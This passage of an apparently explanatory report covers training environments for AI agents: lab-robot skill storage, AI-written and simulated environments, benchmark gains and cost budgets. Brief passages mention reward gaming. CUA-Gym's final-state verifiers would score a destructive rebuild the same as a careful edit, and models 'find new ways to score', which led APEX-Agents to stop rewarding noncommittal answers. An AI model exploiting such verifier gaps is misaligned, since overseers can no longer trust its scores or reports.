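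The pouring program had three adjustable numbers, which controlled how fast the robot's wrist moved and how early it stopped. LabEvolver tuned them over 40 trials. The tuned program's average error on 20 grams of water was 0.083 grams, compared with 0.133 grams for a similar program tuned by hand, and it finished in a little over half the time. LabEvolver then adapted the numbers to other amounts and liquids, including sugar solution and olive oil. With those settings fixed, 41 of 43 test pours came within 0.2 grams of the target.

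Forty trials were enough because people had already written the pouring program and reduced the problem to three numbers. Reinforcement learning on a language model changes billions of numbers and is meant to improve many skills at once. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their system depends on skills and safety rules that people designed, and that these may not cover an unfamiliar operation.

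Wang and colleagues also tested LabEvolver on adjusting a solution's acidity, using three language models. It took an average of 13.4 minutes, compared with 25.8 for a standard method that lets the model react to each measurement but gives it no past experience. Most of that saving came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a much smaller open-weight model, the time fell by only 14%, although the number of liquid additions fell from four to two. A laboratory with a small open model can therefore benefit from stored experience, but these results are too few to show how much.

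LabApprentice gives the agent more freedom. It starts with basic robot controls and safety checks, and the agent writes its own programs for pouring, heating and moving dishes. At the end of each run, the agent saves whatever the next run might need. When splitting water between two dishes, for example, it found that about 0.8 grams arrived after it told the robot to stop, so it saved a rule to stop that much earlier. In the first three runs, at least one dish ended up with the wrong amount, but in the next two, both dishes were right, each after a single pour.

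Xu and colleagues compared these runs with new attempts by the same model without the saved material. The table gives the time for programming and robot movement in minutes, with API costs in brackets.

| Task | First run | Last run | Fresh start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pour a set amount | 21 ($8.79) | 9 ($2.30) | 23 ($8.52) |
| Heat and reweigh a beaker | 25 ($9.81) | 20 ($7.64) | 25 ($10.98) |
| Split water between dishes | 48 ($16.95) | 22 ($5.59) | 79 ($31.00) |
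| Calibrate measuring cells | 20 ($10.43) | 15 ($4.74) | stopped |

The operator stopped the last run that started from scratch after the robot cracked a mould. In simulation, a computer could have restored the mould in moments. In each task, at least 84% of the time saved came from less reasoning and programming, so the agent gained mainly by not rewriting programs it already had. The programs also worked together in the final task, where the agent used 13 of its 14 to prepare and measure two gels and met all eight success criteria.

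The 18 runs cost about $205 in API fees, excluding the robot, the materials and the operator's time. Xu and colleagues ran each condition only once, with one operator and one model on one bench. The fresh starts also came after the other runs, so some of the differences in time may be due to chance or changes at the bench.

### Do stored skills make environments unnecessary?

A custom training environment already looks unnecessary for simple jobs with familiar equipment. If a general model can learn to pour accurately and save a program for doing so within a few hours, a laboratory would gain little by spending months training it on thousands of pours. A person can also read and correct the saved programs, which nobody can do with a model's weights.

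These agents still depend on environments, because general models probably owe much of their programming skill to the coding environments that AI companies built or bought. LabApprentice relies heavily on that skill, since its agent writes code to control the robot and worked out how to operate an unfamiliar instrument from the instrument's manual.

The laboratory bench is also an environment. LabApprentice needed equipment the agent could operate, instruments that could measure success, and a person to prepare the bench and help when something went wrong. It needed far fewer attempts than reinforcement learning, but the environment for those attempts was no simpler. Setting up that environment can be the slowest part. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that took more than a year to develop and debug a mobile robot's workflow with ordinary laboratory instruments.

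The builders' explanations suggest that they are working around a shortage of cheap, realistic attempts to train on. Xu and colleagues say that laboratories offer "no cheap resets or rollouts", and Wang and colleagues say that training a model to control a robot directly often requires expensive data for each setting. If thousands of realistic attempts cost a few dollars each, some of these builders might well have trained their models instead, though their workaround does succeed for pouring and heating.

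The shortage of environments probably still limits harder work. The agents in these studies followed a known recipe or aimed for a target that an instrument could measure within minutes. They did not have to decide which question was worth an experiment, or recognise that a surprising result came from a contaminated sample. An expert can write down some of that judgement for an agent to read. The rest may require practice on many varied experiments whose results arrive days later. Neither LabEvolver nor LabApprentice tests whether a few stored notes can replace that practice.

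Stored skills and training can also support each other. Every LabApprentice run records the agent's interpretation of what happened at each step, along with the instrument readings. A laboratory that used such a system every day could fine-tune a smaller open-weight model on the successful runs and use the measurements to correct a simulated bench. It would then be building a training environment from experiments it had already paid for as part of its normal work.

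## Environments written or simulated by AI models

If AI models could make good environments cheaply, a shortage of environments would no longer limit anyone working in a field the models could cover. A model can write a program that serves as the environment, as Xiaomi's agents did when they built imitation business software. A language model can also act as the environment itself, predicting what a real computer would return for each command the agent sends.

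### Building an environment for expense claims

Suppose a builder wants to train an agent to process a company's expense claims. Systems that write environments differ in detail, but most go through roughly these steps:

1. A model plans the domain. It decides that the company has employees, managers, claims and receipts, and that any claim above $200 needs a second approval.
2. Agents fill a database with people and claims. They also write the tools that the agent in training will use, such as functions that list claims, open a receipt or approve a payment.
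3. A model generates tasks, such as "Approve Maria's travel claims for March, but send back any without a receipt". The request doesn't name the tools, so the agent has to work out which ones it needs.
4. A model writes a verifier. Here it could be a short program that checks that the two valid claims now count as approved, that the third has gone back to Maria, and that nothing else has changed.
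5. Trial agents attempt the tasks, and the system discards any that seem impossible or that the verifier scores inconsistently.

*Agent-World*, from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, bases these steps on real material. It starts from descriptions of existing online tools and companies' product documents, and its agents search the web for data to put in the databases. To make a task, it may pick a chain of tools in which one tool's output feeds the next, run the chain, and have a model describe the result as a request. It keeps a task if a trial agent reaches a consistent answer in at least two of five attempts. It applies a looser standard to tools, keeping any that pass more than half of their own tests, so a function that approved claims correctly but stored the wrong date might be kept.

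A model that writes both the solution and the verifier may make the same mistake in both. *CUA-GYM* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses two agents to create tasks for models that operate ordinary software by looking at the screen and clicking. One agent builds the starting and finished states of a task. The other writes the scoring program from the request and those two states, without access to the code that produced the states. Both agents revise their work until the scoring program can distinguish the two states.

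Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SETA*, make command-line tasks from sources such as Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The tasks are therefore based on problems that people have had and solved. Every test must fail if the agent does nothing and pass when the reference solution runs. These checks miss tests that require something the instruction doesn't mention, because the same agent writes the solution and the tests. Shen and colleagues had another agent examine the tasks that no trial attempt had solved, and it found 94 with flawed designs, about 2% of the total.

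### Results on outside tests

The table gives percentage scores on benchmarks that the builders did not use for training. τ²-Bench tests customer service conversations, BFCL tests the use of software tools, and MCP-Mark tests work with services such as GitHub and Notion. OSWorld-Verified covers desktop software, WebArena covers websites, and Terminal-Bench 2.0 covers command-line work. AWM, a rival of Agent-World, has about 1,000 database-backed environments, and its scores come from Agent-World's team.

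| System | Environments used | Starting model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-World | 1,978 | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 54.6 |
| | | | BFCL | 40.4 | 51.4 |
| | | | MCP-Mark | 2.4 | 8.9 |
| AWM | about 1,000 | Qwen3-8B | τ²-Bench | 26.2 | 34.4 |
| | | | BFCL | 40.4 | 40.0 |
| | | | MCP-Mark | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| CUA-Gym | over 80 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | OSWorld-Verified | 54.5 | 62.1 |
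| | | | WebArena | 40.8 | 44.5 |
| CUA-Gym | over 80 | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | OSWorld-Verified | 62.2 | 72.6 |
| | | | WebArena | 54.0 | 56.0 |
| SETA | 560 | Qwen3-8B | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.1 | 10.7 |
| SETA | 560 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0 | 43.0 |

The τ²-Bench scores are averages across the test's three domains. *Agent-World* reports a higher average, 61.8, for its own 8-billion-parameter model, which doesn't match the model's domain scores.

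Agent-World's large gains came partly from training before reinforcement learning, when the model learned to imitate 40,000 recordings made by a version of ByteDance's much stronger Doubao model. In the scaling result described earlier, the 18.4% average with no environments equals the original Qwen3-8B's average on the same four tests, so the rise to 38.5% probably includes what the model learned from Doubao.

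Later rounds of training separate the two effects better. An agent looked for weaknesses in the trained 14-billion-parameter model, and the system generated tasks aimed at them. Two rounds of reinforcement learning on such tasks raised the BFCL score from 52.4% to 55.8% and the score on MCP-Mark's database tasks from 29.5% to 38.1%. The same procedure raised the scores of another team's 8-billion-parameter model from 47.6% to 50.0% on BFCL and from 9.5% to 15.1% on the database tasks.

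GPT-OSS-120B, the model that wrote Agent-World's environments, scored 4.7% on MCP-Mark, about half the score of the small model that trained in them. Doubao's recordings may explain some of that difference, but the result still suggests that a model can build useful training environments for tasks it does badly itself.

CUA-Gym's gains depend less on a teacher model. Wang and colleagues first trained their models to imitate 3,578 recordings of Claude Sonnet 4.6 completing tasks successfully. The smaller model then scored about 53% on OSWorld-Verified, slightly below its original score, so its improvement to 62.1% came from reinforcement learning. This brought it about level on this test with the larger Qwen model, which is more than ten times its size and scored 62.2% before any CUA-Gym training.

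SETA used no recordings from a teacher model, although Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its environments. After practice in 560 environments, its 8-billion-parameter model averaged 10.7% over eight runs. That is comparable to the 13.0% scored by Nemotron-Terminal-8B, a model of the same size that imitated more than 254,000 recordings. The three-point gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is less certain, because its score varied by about 2.5 points between runs. The starting model affected scores far more than the environments did, since replacing Qwen3-8B with DeepSeek-V4-Flash added about 37 points before any training.

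Wang and colleagues also compared variety with quantity, this time by training the smaller Qwen model to imitate Claude. Spreading 3,000 recordings over 80 environments instead of 10 improved its OSWorld-Verified score modestly. Doubling the recordings to 6,000 across the same 80 environments improved it much more. Wang and colleagues conclude that quantity can't replace variety, but they did not try 6,000 recordings from 10 environments, which would have tested this. The result contrasts with He and colleagues' finding that new environments helped more than new tasks in software repair, perhaps because imitation and reinforcement learning have different requirements.

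### What one environment costs

*Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how many tokens a model used to write environments for command-line agents. It compares four ways of having a model rewrite 100 existing tasks. Each method ran until it had produced 100 new environments whose reference solutions passed their tests. This took between 2.27 million and 2.88 million tokens per method, or about 22,700 to 28,800 per environment.

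Wu and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the environments, but two prices from earlier sections give a range for the cost. One environment would cost 2 or 3 cents at the $0.87 per million output tokens that Xiaomi charges for MiMo-V2.6-Pro, and 34 to 43 cents at the $15 that Mechanize used in its estimates. Both figures are probably too high for those models, since most of the tokens were input, which is usually cheaper. The prompt and completion tokens listed for the most expensive method add up to 2.48 million, not 2.88 million, but the difference is at most 6 cents per environment.

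By comparison, AI companies commonly pay $200 to $2,000 for a task, and Xiaomi spent about $56 on computing power to train Pro on each task. Writing an environment for 43 cents would add less than 1% to that training cost.

The token cost leaves out the 100 original tasks, which already had instructions, solutions and tests. If a company paid experts $500 for each original, its first 100 new environments would cost just over $500 each, and the average would fall only as it made more versions of each original. The token cost also leaves out the engineers who build the system, the machines that run the tests, and the trial attempts used to measure how hard each original is.

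Even so, 100 cheap environments were enough to improve a fairly capable model. Qwen 3.5 35B rose from 23.0% to 29.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 73.4% to 77.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Making close variants of the original tasks raised the scores to only 24.1% and 74.6%. The best method measured how often the model solved each original task, then made the task harder, made it easier or changed its content at about the same difficulty, depending on the result.

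### Keeping up with a model that improves

A fixed set of tasks becomes less useful as the model learns to solve them, so a major advantage of written environments is that their difficulty can be adjusted easily. Shen and colleagues tested how reliably their rewriting agent could do this. When the agent rewrote tasks to make them easier, the median share of tests that Qwen3-8B passed rose from 6% to 38%. When it rewrote tasks to make them harder, the share fell from 83% to 69%. The difficulty moved in the intended direction for 77% of the versions meant to be easier and 60% of those meant to be harder, so making a task harder is evidently less predictable than making it easier.

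*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model both to write environments and to solve them. For each environment, the model also writes a hint, then makes attempts with and without it. Its reward for designing the environment is the average score with the hint minus the average score without it. For example, if the environment is an expense system with an unusual approval rule, and a hint about the rule raises the success rate from 30% to 80%, the reward is 0.5. The reward is zero for an impossible environment, where the hint doesn't help, and for a trivial one, where the model succeeds without it. The reward therefore favours environments that the model can nearly solve.

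With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method beat the best fixed set of environments by an average of 5.3 points on eight tests of mathematics, science, coding and reasoning. It also added 13.9 points on ACEBench-Agent, a test of tool use. Liu and colleagues found that the designer needed documents from a large text collection. A model that relies only on its own knowledge has trouble setting challenges beyond that knowledge and may reinforce its own errors.

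### Half the tasks may be impossible

Models often write environments that look right but do not work. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had a model generate 500 imitation websites in six fields, including shopping, banking and healthcare, with a total of 6,842 tasks. They searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task and found one for only 48.6% of the tasks. The average site had 12.4 defects. Some links led nowhere, some buttons did not respond, and a product might be listed at $49 on one page and $59 on another.

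Simple automatic checks for faults such as dead links raised the share of tasks that could be completed to only 53.2%. Zhang and colleagues then added four checking agents, each looking for a different kind of defect, and a program that repaired the defects they found. The share rose to 94.8%, and people's success rate rose from 36.9% to 91.4%. Generating, checking and repairing all the sites took about 18 million tokens, or 36,000 per site and 2,600 per task.

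Wu and colleagues' command-line environments had a similar yield, with their four methods producing 194 to 210 task folders for every 100 environments accepted. The totals already include the tokens spent on rejected work, so a high failure rate does not make written environments expensive, and the greater risk is failures that go undetected.

To measure the effect on training, Zhang and colleagues trained a small neural network to choose what to click or type, then tested it on three outside benchmarks. The table gives its success rates in percent.

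| Training environments | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw websites | 12.4 | 29.6 | 38.9 |
| Repaired websites | 14.7 | 37.2 | 48.5 |
| Repaired websites, with credit for partial progress | 18.6 | 43.8 | 55.4 |

Repair clearly helped on WebShop and MiniWoB++, but on WebArena the gain from repair alone was within the margin of error. Much of the overall gain on all three benchmarks came from the extra credit for partial progress.

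The network had fewer than 10 million parameters and was not a language model, so the effect on a language model could differ. Impossible tasks might do less harm in the group-based training that Xiaomi used, where they only waste computing power. If half the tasks were impossible, the computing cost per useful task would roughly double, from $56 to $112 at Xiaomi's rates.

Faults that corrupt the stored data are worse because attempts still receive scores, but the scores are wrong. A builder who checks only that tasks are possible would miss these faults. When Zhang and colleagues removed the check on changes to their sites' databases, an agent could still complete 93.9% of the tasks, but the trained network's success rate on new synthetic sites fell from 58.7% to 48.1%.

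### Environments that work too well

An environment can also leave out problems that occur in real work. In the expense system, every receipt opens immediately and Maria's manager knows exactly what to ask for, but in a real company the receipt server may fail and the manager may change the request halfway through.

Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Act under Noise*, added noise to synthetic environments. Their simulated users gave vague requests, contradicted themselves or included irrelevant details. The tools sometimes returned errors, incomplete results or misleading information. Training began in clean environments, and the share of rollouts with noise rose to as much as half as the model learned to cope. The underlying task stayed the same, so the verifier could still score each rollout.

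They tested the models in six service settings, including shops, airlines and food delivery, with similar kinds of disturbance. The table averages the success rates over all six.

| Model | No extra training | Clean environments | Noisy environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

Agents trained in clean environments learned skills that were useful in messy conditions, and adding noise to the training improved the results further. Chen and colleagues also report gains on the undisturbed versions of the tests. Builders can therefore partly fix environments that are too clean, at least for the kinds of trouble they think to include.

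Other simplifications are harder to fix. CUA-Gym's imitation web applications leave out logins, third-party services, network delays, rate limits, and rare server failures. Its verifiers check only the final state, so an agent that deleted a spreadsheet and rebuilt it would score the same as one that edited a single cell.

Making a task easier can also make it less realistic. In one of Wu and colleagues' original tasks, the model had to set up a running program, manage its log files and detect repeated crashes. The model never succeeded, so the system replaced the running program with a fixed set of log files. The model can still learn to recognise crashes in a log from the new task, but not to manage a running program.

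### A language model as the environment

A language model that simulates an environment needs no database or tools. It can respond to any command, including ones a programmer would not have foreseen. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys this approach alongside written environments. The model receives the current state and the agent's action, and predicts either the whole new state or only what has changed. Predicting only the change suits web pages, because a page can be thousands of tokens long and a click may alter only a few elements.

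In simple, well-structured text games, trained simulators predict the next state correctly about 99% of the time, but errors can accumulate over a long task. If errors were independent and uncorrected, a simulated rollout would stay accurate for 50 steps about 61% of the time and for 100 steps about 37%. The expense simulator might show a claim as approved and then, 20 steps later, show it as still pending.

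Training such a simulator may also require the environment it is supposed to replace. Li and colleagues describe a study that collected 40,000 to 70,000 recordings from each of five text environments. Another project avoided this requirement by having a language model play the user, the agent and the environment, starting from a handful of examples. That is much cheaper, but the model can only generate behaviour that is plausible under its own predictions.

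Simulation also costs money at every step. Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their websites in which a language model predicted the result of every action. This version agreed with a reference version 97.1% of the time and used about 22,400 tokens per attempt. Wu and colleagues used only slightly more tokens than that to write an entire environment, which could then run any number of attempts.

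Combining the two methods worked nearly as well and used much less computation. An ordinary program handled actions such as scrolling and opening pages, and a language model wrote only the changes to stored data, which the program checked before accepting. Agreement with the reference version was 96.3%, token use fell to 3,900 per attempt, and the system ran almost nine times as many attempts per hour. Without the checks, agreement fell to 88.2%.

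Accurate simulation is useful only if it leads to good training. *Agent-World* compares its model with Simulator-8B, which other researchers trained in simulated environments. On τ²-Bench, Simulator-8B scored 31.8%, compared with 26.2% for the original Qwen3-8B and 54.6% for Agent-World's model. On BFCL, Simulator-8B scored 23.9%, below the original Qwen3-8B's 40.4%.

Agent-World attributes these results to simulators' failure to capture complex changes of state. That may be part of the explanation, but Simulator-8B's score on a set of single-turn BFCL questions also fell, from 90.2% to 47.6%. Those questions don't require a model to track a changing state, so some of the damage probably came from the form of the training data. The two models also trained on different tasks and amounts of data.

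Zhuo and colleagues made a somewhat fairer comparison in their security experiments by training the same Qwen3 models on real and on invented puzzle sessions. The invented sessions gave better results, but there were far more of them and they relied on people's published solutions, so the experiments don't show that an invented session is as useful as a real one.

### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, objects that the world is far more complex than any simulator. On this view, an agent should learn mainly from the world itself and keep learning while it works. A simulator contains only what its builder, human or AI, included. In the expense system, an employee might split a $390 dinner into two claims to avoid the second approval. If the model that wrote the system left out such cases, the agent would get no practice at noticing them.

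The best argument for simulated environments is that each one only has to copy the part of the world that matters for one job. An expense system, for example, is a program, so another program can copy it closely, and differences matter only if they change what the agent should do. Experience with the real system can then correct for what the copy missed. Cursor trains its coding agent this way, first in simulated sessions and then on live customer use, which brings smaller improvements.

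Results on unfamiliar tests partly support this reply. CUA-Gym's two models improved by 3.7 and 2.0 points on WebArena, whose websites they had not used in training. On a test of building software from source code, SETA's model solved 6 of the 15 problems, up from 1, when given four attempts at each. It also improved from 15% to 24% at translating programs between languages.

CUA-Gym's gains on OSWorld-Verified were much larger, at 7.6 and 10.4 points, so some of the skill does not transfer. WebArena's sites are also copies that researchers built, and the other benchmarks run in controlled settings. Improving on all of them would not prove that an agent does better work in a real company. To test that, a company could give the trained and untrained agents the same real claims and have its accountants check the results.

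### Which fields AI-made environments can reach

AI-made environments work best where software can express the rules or where models already know the subject well from text. Command-line work meets both conditions, because the real tools are free to install and the internet has many explanations of how to use them. Common office software nearly meets both. In these fields, a builder can get thousands of tasks without paying experts for each one, so the number of environments is unlikely to be the main limit on the agent. Computing power, the starting model and the quality of the checks are more likely limits.

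The same methods work for only part of network defence. A model can write the simulated computers, user accounts and log files, but its simulation of how real employees behave and how an intruder would react to discovery is guesswork. An agent trained to defend the network may then learn to beat the simulated intruder but fail against a different one, as happened in hand-built simulators.

To simulate a laboratory, a program can track how much liquid is in each container, and a language model can describe a well-known reaction, but neither can reliably predict what an untested mixture will do. Writing more simulated experiments would not help, because they would rely on the same unreliable predictions.

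Private rules are a more practical obstacle for many firms. A hospital may require staff to phone the ward before cancelling a blood test, even though its software allows them to cancel it immediately. A model given only the software would write a verifier that rewards cancelling without phoning. The rule isn't in public text, so someone at the hospital has to explain it. The model can then include it in hundreds of tasks for very little money.

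## The cost of building a private environment for a new domain

Even a firm that uses AI to write tasks cheaply must build the environment in which they run, check the tasks and keep them working. In 2025, the startup OpenPipe trained ART·E, an agent that answers questions by searching a person's email. This small project has unusually complete public records of what that work took.

OpenPipe trained ART·E from Qwen2.5-14B, an open-weight model with 14 billion parameters. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) reports that ART·E reached 96% accuracy, compared with 90% for OpenAI's o3, the best of the general models OpenPipe tried. The training run cost about $80 in rented computing power, and the project took an experienced engineer about a week.

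### How OpenPipe got its emails, questions and verifier

The agent needed large, realistic inboxes to search, and few people would hand over their own. OpenPipe used about 500,000 emails that became public during investigations into fraud at Enron, an American energy company.

To make tasks, OpenPipe gave a language model batches of 20 emails and asked it for questions the inbox's owner might ask, along with the answers. Corbitt says the model was Gemini 2.5 Pro, while ZenML's *Building ART·E* (2025), a summary of OpenPipe's written account, says it was GPT-4.1. The model also rated how realistic each question was, and OpenPipe dropped the unrealistic ones, leaving about 4,000.

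One question in a published sample, *enron emails sample questions*, asks whether the date of a public meeting in San Diego has changed. The stored answer is that the meeting moved from 15 to 12 September 2000. Some questions make less sense. One, dated 6 June 2000, asks when a technology showcase is scheduled, but the stored answer is 19 May, which had already passed. The model rated that question 0.5 out of 1 for realism.

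The verifier was a language model that compared the agent's answer with the stored one, which is much easier than judging an answer without a reference. OpenPipe still had to adjust it several times, because people can reasonably disagree about which differences in wording matter.

Computing power was cheap because the model was small and the tasks were short. The agent had three tools and at most ten steps per task, and the whole run took less than a day on one chip. Each update used 12 questions with four rollouts each, so two passes through all 4,000 questions would make 32,000 rollouts, at about a quarter of a cent each. The true cost per rollout is a little higher because OpenPipe kept some questions for testing. By comparison, Xiaomi spent $1.13 per rollout on the smaller of its MiMo-V2.6 models.

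If the engineer cost $4,000 for the week (about $200,000 a year), labour cost 50 times as much as the $80 final run. OpenPipe ran 15 training jobs while tuning its settings, but at $80 each they would cost $1,200, still much less than the labour.

Another team might need far more than a week, because OpenPipe had its own training software, an engineer who already knew the method, and a free collection of real emails. Prime Intellect's *ART-E / ART*, an advertisement for paid programming work, offered between $200 and $800, depending on the job. The easy job was the email task, and the hard one was making tasks portable in both directions between OpenPipe's software and Prime Intellect's. The lower end is probably closer to the price of copying an environment that somebody else has designed.

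### A formula for the total

The cost of a private environment has five parts:

Environment cost = W + (N × c) + Q + R + U

- W is the cost of building the world, meaning the software, data or equipment.
- N is the number of tasks, and c is the cost of writing one task and its verifier.
- Q is the cost of checking that the tasks and tools work.
- R is the cost of running copies of the environment during training.
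- U is the cost of upkeep.

The computing power that runs and updates the model is a separate bill.

Checking an environment for faults is easy to underestimate. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training open-weight models on 1,928 tasks in banking, consulting and law. Before training, engineers found that the slide-editing tool returned nothing even when it had worked, and that the PDF reader scrambled tables. Fixing such faults raised the untrained model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69%, roughly the same gain as one pass of training would have produced on the faulty version.

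Mercor also recommends training the model repeatedly on about 32 tasks as a cheap test before the main run. If the model can't learn even those, something is broken. In Mercor's case, tasks that relied on comparing files before and after the agent's work were hard to learn until engineers replaced the comparison program.

An environment still needs upkeep after training begins, because models find new ways to score and outgrow easy tasks. Mercor released APEX-Agents, a public test in the same three professions, in January 2026, and by September it had to revise the tasks, tools and grading. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, among other changes, the new version stops rewarding noncommittal answers.

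The three budgets below are for hypothetical projects. In each, an engineer costs $4,000 a week, training makes one pass through the tasks with 16 rollouts per task, and compute costs $1.13 per rollout, as it did for Xiaomi's smaller model.

### Public records with automatic checks

Suppose a local newspaper wants an agent that answers questions about a city's spending. The city publishes its payments and contracts, so the newspaper can load them into a database. One task might be to find which supplier received the most money for road repairs last year, and the verifier can look up the correct answer with a prepared query.

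A database can even supply practice tasks without anyone writing questions. *EnvLunch* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) generates valid sequences of database operations, runs them, and gives the agent only the final result. The agent has to find a sequence that produces the same result. Training on these tasks before ordinary reinforcement learning helped more than having the model write its own tasks for the same databases. The newspaper would still need questions in ordinary language, since its reporters won't have the result in advance.

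*EnactToM* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents can work out what others know, reports the cost of using models to write tasks. Generating one candidate task cost $0.74, but the builders rejected most candidates, so each accepted task cost $9.70. The paper suggests $1 to $10 per task as a rule of thumb.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| World | $8,000 to $24,000 | Assumed: 2 to 6 engineer-weeks |
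| 4,000 tasks | $4,000 to $40,000 | $1 to $10 each, from *EnactToM*; number assumed |
| Checking | $4,000 | Assumed: 1 engineer-week |
| Running copies | $1,000 | Assumed: 1.5 cents per rollout |
| Upkeep for a year | $8,000 | Assumed: 2 engineer-weeks |
| **Environment total** | **$25,000 to $77,000** | |
| **Computing power** | **$72,000** | 64,000 rollouts at $1.13 |

The environment costs between about a third of the computing bill and slightly more than the whole bill. If the model were as small and the rollouts as short as OpenPipe's, the same 64,000 rollouts would cost about $160 in computing, and the environment would cost at least 150 times that.

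### A software replica with expert-written tasks

Suppose a company that manages rented flats wants an agent to handle leases, repairs and service charges in its software. An agent learning on the live system could send tenants wrong bills, so the company needs a replica for training. Experienced property managers have to write the training tasks, because many of the rules are not in the software.

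Tasks usually sell for $200 to $2,000 each, so 1,000 of them cost $200,000 to $2 million. A replica adds $20,000 to $300,000. In *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, explains that a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour costs $1,500 before any profit. Mercor charges $50 to $10,000 per task.

| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
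| Replica | $20,000 to $300,000 | Market prices |
| 1,000 tasks | $200,000 to $2,000,000 | Market prices; number assumed |
| Checking | $10,000 to $40,000 | Assumed: experts redo 200 tasks, at 20 to 80 minutes each and $150 an hour |
| Running copies | $4,000 | Assumed: 25 cents per rollout |
| Upkeep for a year | $40,000 to $400,000 | Assumed: a fifth of the tasks need replacing |
| **Environment total** | **$274,000 to $2.74 million** | |
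| **Computing power** | **$18,000** | 16,000 rollouts at $1.13 |

The environment costs 15 to 152 times as much as the computing power.

*EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* (Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026) describes a real project of this size, a simulated customer support department at a computer parts shop, built by the data company Surge AI. It has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, such as orders and warranties. Experts wrote the tasks and scoring guides. One pass through 1,000 tasks, with 16 rollouts each, raised the score of the open-weight model GLM 4.6 from 25.37% to 36.76% on 150 tasks kept out of training. Surge has not published the cost. GLM 4.6 uses 32 billion parameters per token, more than one of the two MiMo models and fewer than the other, so at Xiaomi's rates the computing power would have cost $18,000 to $56,000.

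Judging by the labour behind APEX-Agents, the world could cost more than this budget allows. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that 256 experts contributed to its 480 tasks. Teams spent five to ten days acting out each of 33 projects, sending emails and producing spreadsheets, so that the agents would have realistic files to work with. If each team had four people working eight-hour days at $150 an hour, one such world cost $24,000 to $48,000. With an average of 14.5 tasks per world, that is about $1,700 to $3,300 per task, excluding the cost of writing the task itself. Foody says experts now have models fill in much of this material from an outline, which should make it cheaper.

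Vidgen and colleagues also had a fifth of the tasks redone by experts who had not worked on them. Each task took an average of 1.37 hours to redo, or about $205 at the same rate, and the experts found minor problems in 10% of them. Without this check, a set of 1,000 tasks of similar quality would contain about 100 with minor problems.

### A laboratory with real equipment

Suppose a paint maker wants an agent that can mix paints to match a given colour and thickness. A robot arm mixes the paints, and instruments measure the result. The verifier is simple, but each rollout uses paint and occupies the arm.

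| Item | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $100,000 to $300,000 | Assumed |
| Making it work together | $100,000 to $200,000 | Assumed: one engineer for 6 to 12 months |
| 200 tasks | $10,000 to $40,000 | Assumed: $50 to $200 each |
| Checking | $10,000 | Assumed: a chemist for a month |
| Running experiments | $64,000 to $320,000 | Assumed: 3,200 experiments at $20 to $100 |
| Upkeep for a year | $60,000 to $100,000 | Assumed: a part-time technician and spare parts |
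| **Environment total** | **$344,000 to $970,000** | |
| **Computing power** | **$3,600** | 3,200 rollouts at $1.13 |

The environment costs roughly 95 to 270 times as much as the computing power and provides only 200 tasks. If each experiment takes 20 minutes, one arm working day and night needs 44 days to finish. Renting eight AI chips for all that time would cost about $39,000, at the hourly rate of $4.55 per chip implied by Xiaomi's bill. The laboratory would therefore want to collect results in batches and rent the chips only to update the model.

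### When environments cost more than computing power

For a single training run, the environment costs more than the computing power when the average cost of a task, including its share of the other environment costs, is higher than the average computing cost per task. Computing cost per task varies enormously between projects. The table includes two examples from Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* and a run described by Foody, in which GLM 4.7 trained on 1,800 professional tasks with about $500,000 of computing power.

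| Training run | Computing power per task |
|---|---|
| OpenPipe's email agent | about 2 cents |
| SkyRL-SQL, for database queries | 60 cents |
| MiniMax-M1, a reasoning model | $3.60 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | $18 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | $56 |
| GLM 4.7 on professional tasks | about $280 |
| Mechanize's estimate for leading AI companies | $2,400 |

The property company's environment works out at $274 to $2,744 per task. That is more than the computing cost in nearly every run listed, though the lower half of the range is well below Mechanize's estimate. The newspaper's environment costs $6 to $19 per task, so anyone training a model like MiMo-V2.6-Pro would spend less on the environment than on computing.

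Foody's example is the best real check on the ratio of task costs to computing costs. Foody mentions a price of $2,000 each for legal tasks. At that price, 1,800 tasks would cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computing power. Each buyer may pay much less, though, because Mercor sells tasks like these to several customers. The model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%.

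Zhu and Kang calculate higher ratios of data cost to computing cost, 167 for SkyRL-SQL and 28 for MiniMax-M1, but they assume that every training example cost $100. They note that data would still cost more than computing at $10 per example. The price might be even lower, since a company can have a model write the examples. At $1 each, MiniMax's 140,000 examples would cost $140,000, less than a third of its $500,000 computing bill.

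Zhu and Kang also estimate that data-labelling companies' revenue in 2024 was 3.1 times the cost of training that year's leading models, counting only each model's final training run. Computing power is by far the larger expense in Anthropic's accounts, but those also include experiments and serving customers. A small firm should likewise budget for more than one training run.

The next table shows how the property company's ratio changes with different choices.

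| Choice | Environment | Computing power | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run, expert-written tasks | $274,000 to $2.74 million | $18,000 | 15 to 152 |
| 20 runs with the same tasks | $350,000 to $2.82 million | $362,000 | 1 to 8 |
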